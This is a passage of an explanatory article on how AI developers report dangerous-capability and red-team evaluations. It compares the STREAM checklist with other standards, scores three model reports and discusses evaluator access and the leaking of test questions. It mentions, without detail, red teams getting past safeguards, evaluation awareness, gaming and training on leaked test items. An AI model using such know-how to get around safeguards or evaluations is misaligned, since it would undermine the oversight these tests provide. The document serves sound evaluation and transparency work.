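- *Results interpretation* (5): the conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, expected improvements, the time available before release, and any disagreements.

A report earns half a point on a criterion if it meets all the minimum requirements, and a full point if it also meets most or all of the additional ones. Some criteria are alternatives. For instance, three apply only if people grade the answers and three only if a model does, so 23 apply to a model-graded test with a human comparison. Scorers apply the criteria to each test separately, except for the last group, which they can apply once to the whole report. Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer who uses a public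 benchmark has to repeat the expert scores from the benchmark's paper to get credit for them.

One criterion in the last group concerns the evidence that would have changed the conclusion. Suppose the pharmacy reports that version 4.2 is safe enough to release, and we score that statement by STREAM's rule:

- It earns nothing if the report gives only the conclusion and the test results.
- It earns half a point if the report adds that two confirmed overdoses in the 5,000 customer conversations would have stopped the release.
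- It earns a full point if the report also states whether the pharmacy registered this rule before the test, in public or with a credible outsider such as the medicines regulator.

The criterion protects against a team finding two overdoses and then deciding that both were special cases. Read literally, though, it would also give the full point to a report disclosing that the pharmacy registered nothing, because STREAM grades reports on disclosure. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as readers can see the flaws.

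STREAM's model answer for this criterion, written for an invented company, lists five conditions and raises the risk level if three of them hold. One condition is that a red team gets past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. That percentage depends on how long the red team worked and what it tried, but STREAM's first version does not cover red teaming. Its closest criterion, on elicitation, requires a report to name the active safeguards and state whether the testers tried to get past them. For full credit, the report must also describe how hard they tried, for example in hours.

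Developers may leave out details that could help an attacker. They lose no points for this if the report states that they gave those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body vouches for the details. For example, a company could withhold its methods for bypassing a filter while the institute confirms that its attempts were thorough.

### The other standards and whom they bind

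*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covers AI evaluations in general. Its framework comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of university and company researchers, and draws on 52 papers and interviews with practitioners. It covers an evaluation's design, preparation, execution, maintenance and publication. Unlike STREAM, it has no mandatory fields, and a partly completed card is still usable. Software fills in much of each card from public data, so evaluators have less to re-enter. None of the framework's groups of items is specific to red teaming, although one covers contamination, gaming and evaluation awareness.

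In 2025, Staufer, Yang, Reuel and Casper proposed *Audit Cards* for reporting the circumstances of an evaluation. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the cards record constraints such as computing and access to data, and whether anyone reviewed the work independently. Readers of a red-team report also need this information. Like Evaluation Cards, Audit Cards are a proposal from researchers, and nobody is required to use them.

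Governments have published guidance too. NIST released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The guide is voluntary, and NIST expects to write separate guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. In July, NAAIMES published guidance on automated evaluation for third-party evaluators, which builds on the NIST guide and still links to the draft version. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, dates the NAAIMES guidance to 24 July and lists what it leaves out, including red teaming, tests of agents, and tests of how a model tends to behave.

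Under the NAAIMES guidance, evaluators, including adversarial testers, should document whether safeguards were on or off, and record any attempts to get past them, the methods used and the effects. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will next agree on further practices, with particular attention to agents.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to write a model report for the EU's AI Office. According to a footnote in the NAAIMES guidance, an appendix to the Code also requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the test was meant to measure and not a fault in the test, such as a broken grader. External validity means that the result carries over to real conditions.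 A red-team success rate would lack external validity if a company presented it as the rate among customers.

An academic conference could also enforce a standard. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes this for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Its definition of a safety claim includes summaries of red teaming. It gives the example of a claim that training cut toxic outputs by 80%. To check that claim, outsiders would need the original model, the training settings, the scoring model used in training and the evaluation software. Developers almost never release the last two.

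### How three reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to score the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. For most tests, two analysts scored each criterion separately, and all three researchers then settled the disagreements. The researchers also sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

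Of the 23 criteria in their summary, at least one test in one report fully met 8, and 16 were at least partly met somewhere. No report met the other seven. Individual tests did much worse than this combined score:

- The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for one with long answers on biological risks.
- The Claude Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test.
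- The Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19.

Developers could have published much of the missing information, since a competitor had already published something similar. For example, the Gemini report gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human expert scores, while the other two reports gave expert scores but no confidence intervals.

All three researchers helped write STREAM, so the scores measure the reports against their own idea of good reporting. They acknowledge that others could score some items differently. They chose companies whose reports were unusually detailed, and left out some companies that had published no report on their leading model or too little to score. The results describe early 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

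The o3 report's account of the virology test shows the effect one such gap can have. In the test, the model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure.

| Field | In the o3 report |
|---|---|
| Answer format | Given (choose one correct option) |
| Human expert scores | Given |
| Confidence interval | Missing |
| How the format could affect the result | Missing |
| Example question | Missing |
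| Full account of prompts, tools and budgets | Missing |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | Missing |

In this format, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so a reader could conclude that the new model was no better at troubleshooting. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required them to pick every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Scores in the easier format may have hit a ceiling that hid the improvement.

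SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have mentioned the difference. OpenAI could still have warned that an easy format may stop distinguishing between models. In the same report, it clearly explained how it had converted another test from multiple choice to open questions. It could also have filled the last row of the table by publishing its internal thresholds for deciding when a model might have reached a dangerous level.

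Missing human scores can mislead in the other direction. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, and Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and came close to them on the rest. However, the experts had taken the virology test in a harder format than the model, so part of the model's apparent advantage on that test came from the format.

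### What a larger survey found

Ghosh and colleagues used an automated check to see whether about 102,000 published results, from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, came with the basic settings needed to repeat them, such as the temperature and the prompt template. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. When a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same thing, the developers' reports gave none of these settings, and the outside parties' reports gave 16.6% of them.

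These figures come from databases that people use to compare models, so a setting that a company disclosed only in the text of a long report may count as missing. The figures therefore probably understate what developers have disclosed.

The survey also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party, so a score can rarely be checked against another source. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. That share may not apply to single-source scores, because organisations may be more likely to repeat popular or disputed tests. It is still a reason to be careful with such a score when its settings are missing.

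### What outside evaluators can see

When a government institute vouches for details that a company withholds, its access to the model limits how reliable its assurance can be. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

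For the model itself, they distinguish three levels:

- *Black-box access*: evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning.
- *Grey-box access*: evaluators also see some internal information, such as the probabilities of the tokens.
- *White-box access*: evaluators see all the internal signals and can train the model further.

The level of access limits which tests are possible. Importance sampling, for instance, requires at least grey-box access, so readers need to know the level before they can judge a report of no failures.

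Black-box access, the first level under Charnock and colleagues' definitions, can still be very useful to an evaluator. METR had only this level of access to GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it had the model's raw reasoning and a version without guardrails. Outside evaluators often have little time as well. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5.

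Charnock and colleagues combine the three levels with the amount of information to define three access levels for reports:

| Level | Model access | Information from the company | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test results |

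The EU Code requires its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word in practical terms. It allows for best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues interpret their three levels as matching these in that order, and they expect the standards to change.

Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Token probabilities can reveal the size of a model, and evaluators given a version that never refuses could misuse it or leak its outputs. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely, and point to safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements. Companies can also let evaluators analyze a model's internal signals through an interface, without handing over the model. Supervising this access takes staff time, and some of the technical tools are still too slow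 for very large computations. None of these objections applies to reporting the access, since stating that evaluators had black-box access for four days reveals no secrets.

### Disclosure, misuse and leaked questions

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI Safety Institute, proposes giving three audiences different levels of detail about an adversarial test, so that the record doesn't help attackers. The public would get the test's purpose, settings and limits, and an outline of its method. Trusted bodies such as government institutes could receive more sensitive material under controls. Developers may need to see the vulnerabilities in full to fix them.

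If the test set is dangerous, ISED suggests publishing how the evaluators built and checked it, perhaps with made-up examples. McCaslin and colleagues would accept a real question with the sensitive parts blacked out. A reader can then see whether a test requires facts or a working plan. The Claude Opus 4 report described 33 private questions on bioweapons only in general terms, without making this distinction.

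The other risk is that published questions end up in the training data of later models. ISED recommends keeping back a large share of the questions, because developers can also use published ones to generate similar training material. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the hidden ones, it was probably trained on them or on similar material.

SecureBio goes further with its private tests by withholding the solutions from developers and reporting only overall scores, so that no company can train its model for particular tasks. But the Princeton researchers who commented on NIST's draft wanted to know how much results vary on each task, which an overall score cannot show. An independent body that holds the questions could publish the spread of results across tasks without naming the tasks.

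### Deadlines, checklists and unreported tests

Safety teams often finish their tests shortly before a release, and filling in a long checklist takes time away from testing. McCaslin and colleagues reply that many STREAM criteria take only a few sentences and that their template may save time. That is plausible for details the team already knows, such as the number of questions or the model version. Comparisons with people cost more. In their model answer, 15 experts work for up to 8 hours at $200 an hour, which comes to up to $24,000 before bonuses and recruitment. STREAM allows reports to leave the comparison out for a good reason, which can include high cost.

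They also want reports to state how long the team had to consider the results before the release, since some companies have allowed only hours or days. A team with little time can follow the advice of France's AI evaluation institute, summarised by UK AISI, to first work out which decision the test will inform and which results would change it, then start with light tests and investigate further only if they show something.

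Another objection is that a checklist rewards form over substance. A pharmacy could fill in every field of its record and still have used a grader that misses most overdoses. To make empty answers harder to give, McCaslin and colleagues ask about the expertise of the question writers and whether anyone else checked the answer key, rather than asking vaguely how the developers made the test. They also had five people score two real reports with a late draft of the checklist, and clarified the wording after comparing the results. ISED warns that overly rigid templates can encourage gaming or limit innovation, and recommends keeping them flexible.

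Flexible standards have their own weakness, because evaluators face no consequences for leaving a field blank. Ghosh and colleagues argue that few people fill in long forms, so software should collect information that already exists. But software cannot collect a setting that nobody has published. McCaslin and colleagues cite the success of a required checklist that the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2019 to make machine-learning papers easier to reproduce. A conference can reject a paper, but a company that skips most of STREAM can still release its model. A checklist's success may therefore depend less on its design than on whether someone can refuse an incomplete one.

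A checklist for reported tests cannot reveal tests that a company ran but did not report. Suppose the pharmacy runs its automated search five times, each with a different model writing the questions, and each run would find three overdoses on average. Each run then has about a 5% chance of finding none, and the chance that at least one of the five finds none is about 23%. The pharmacy could publish that run alone with every field on the checklist complete. To meet one STREAM criterion, a report must give results under other conditions or state that nobody tested any, but outsiders would find it hard to catch a false statement.

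Registering tests in advance is the most direct remedy. NAAIMES treats it as best practice for evaluators to document and approve their experiments before they get access to the model. If the pharmacy had given the regulator a list of its five planned searches and then reported on only one, the regulator would have known to ask about the other four. This works only for planned tests, but red-teamers who follow up a surprise mid-search can still register their budget and stopping rule.

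Some companies publish so little that there is hardly anything to grade against a checklist. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on their overall openness, including how they report tests. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26, although anyone can download their models. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of the 13 companies submitted their own transparency reports for the index, and the index's researchers had to prepare the other six.
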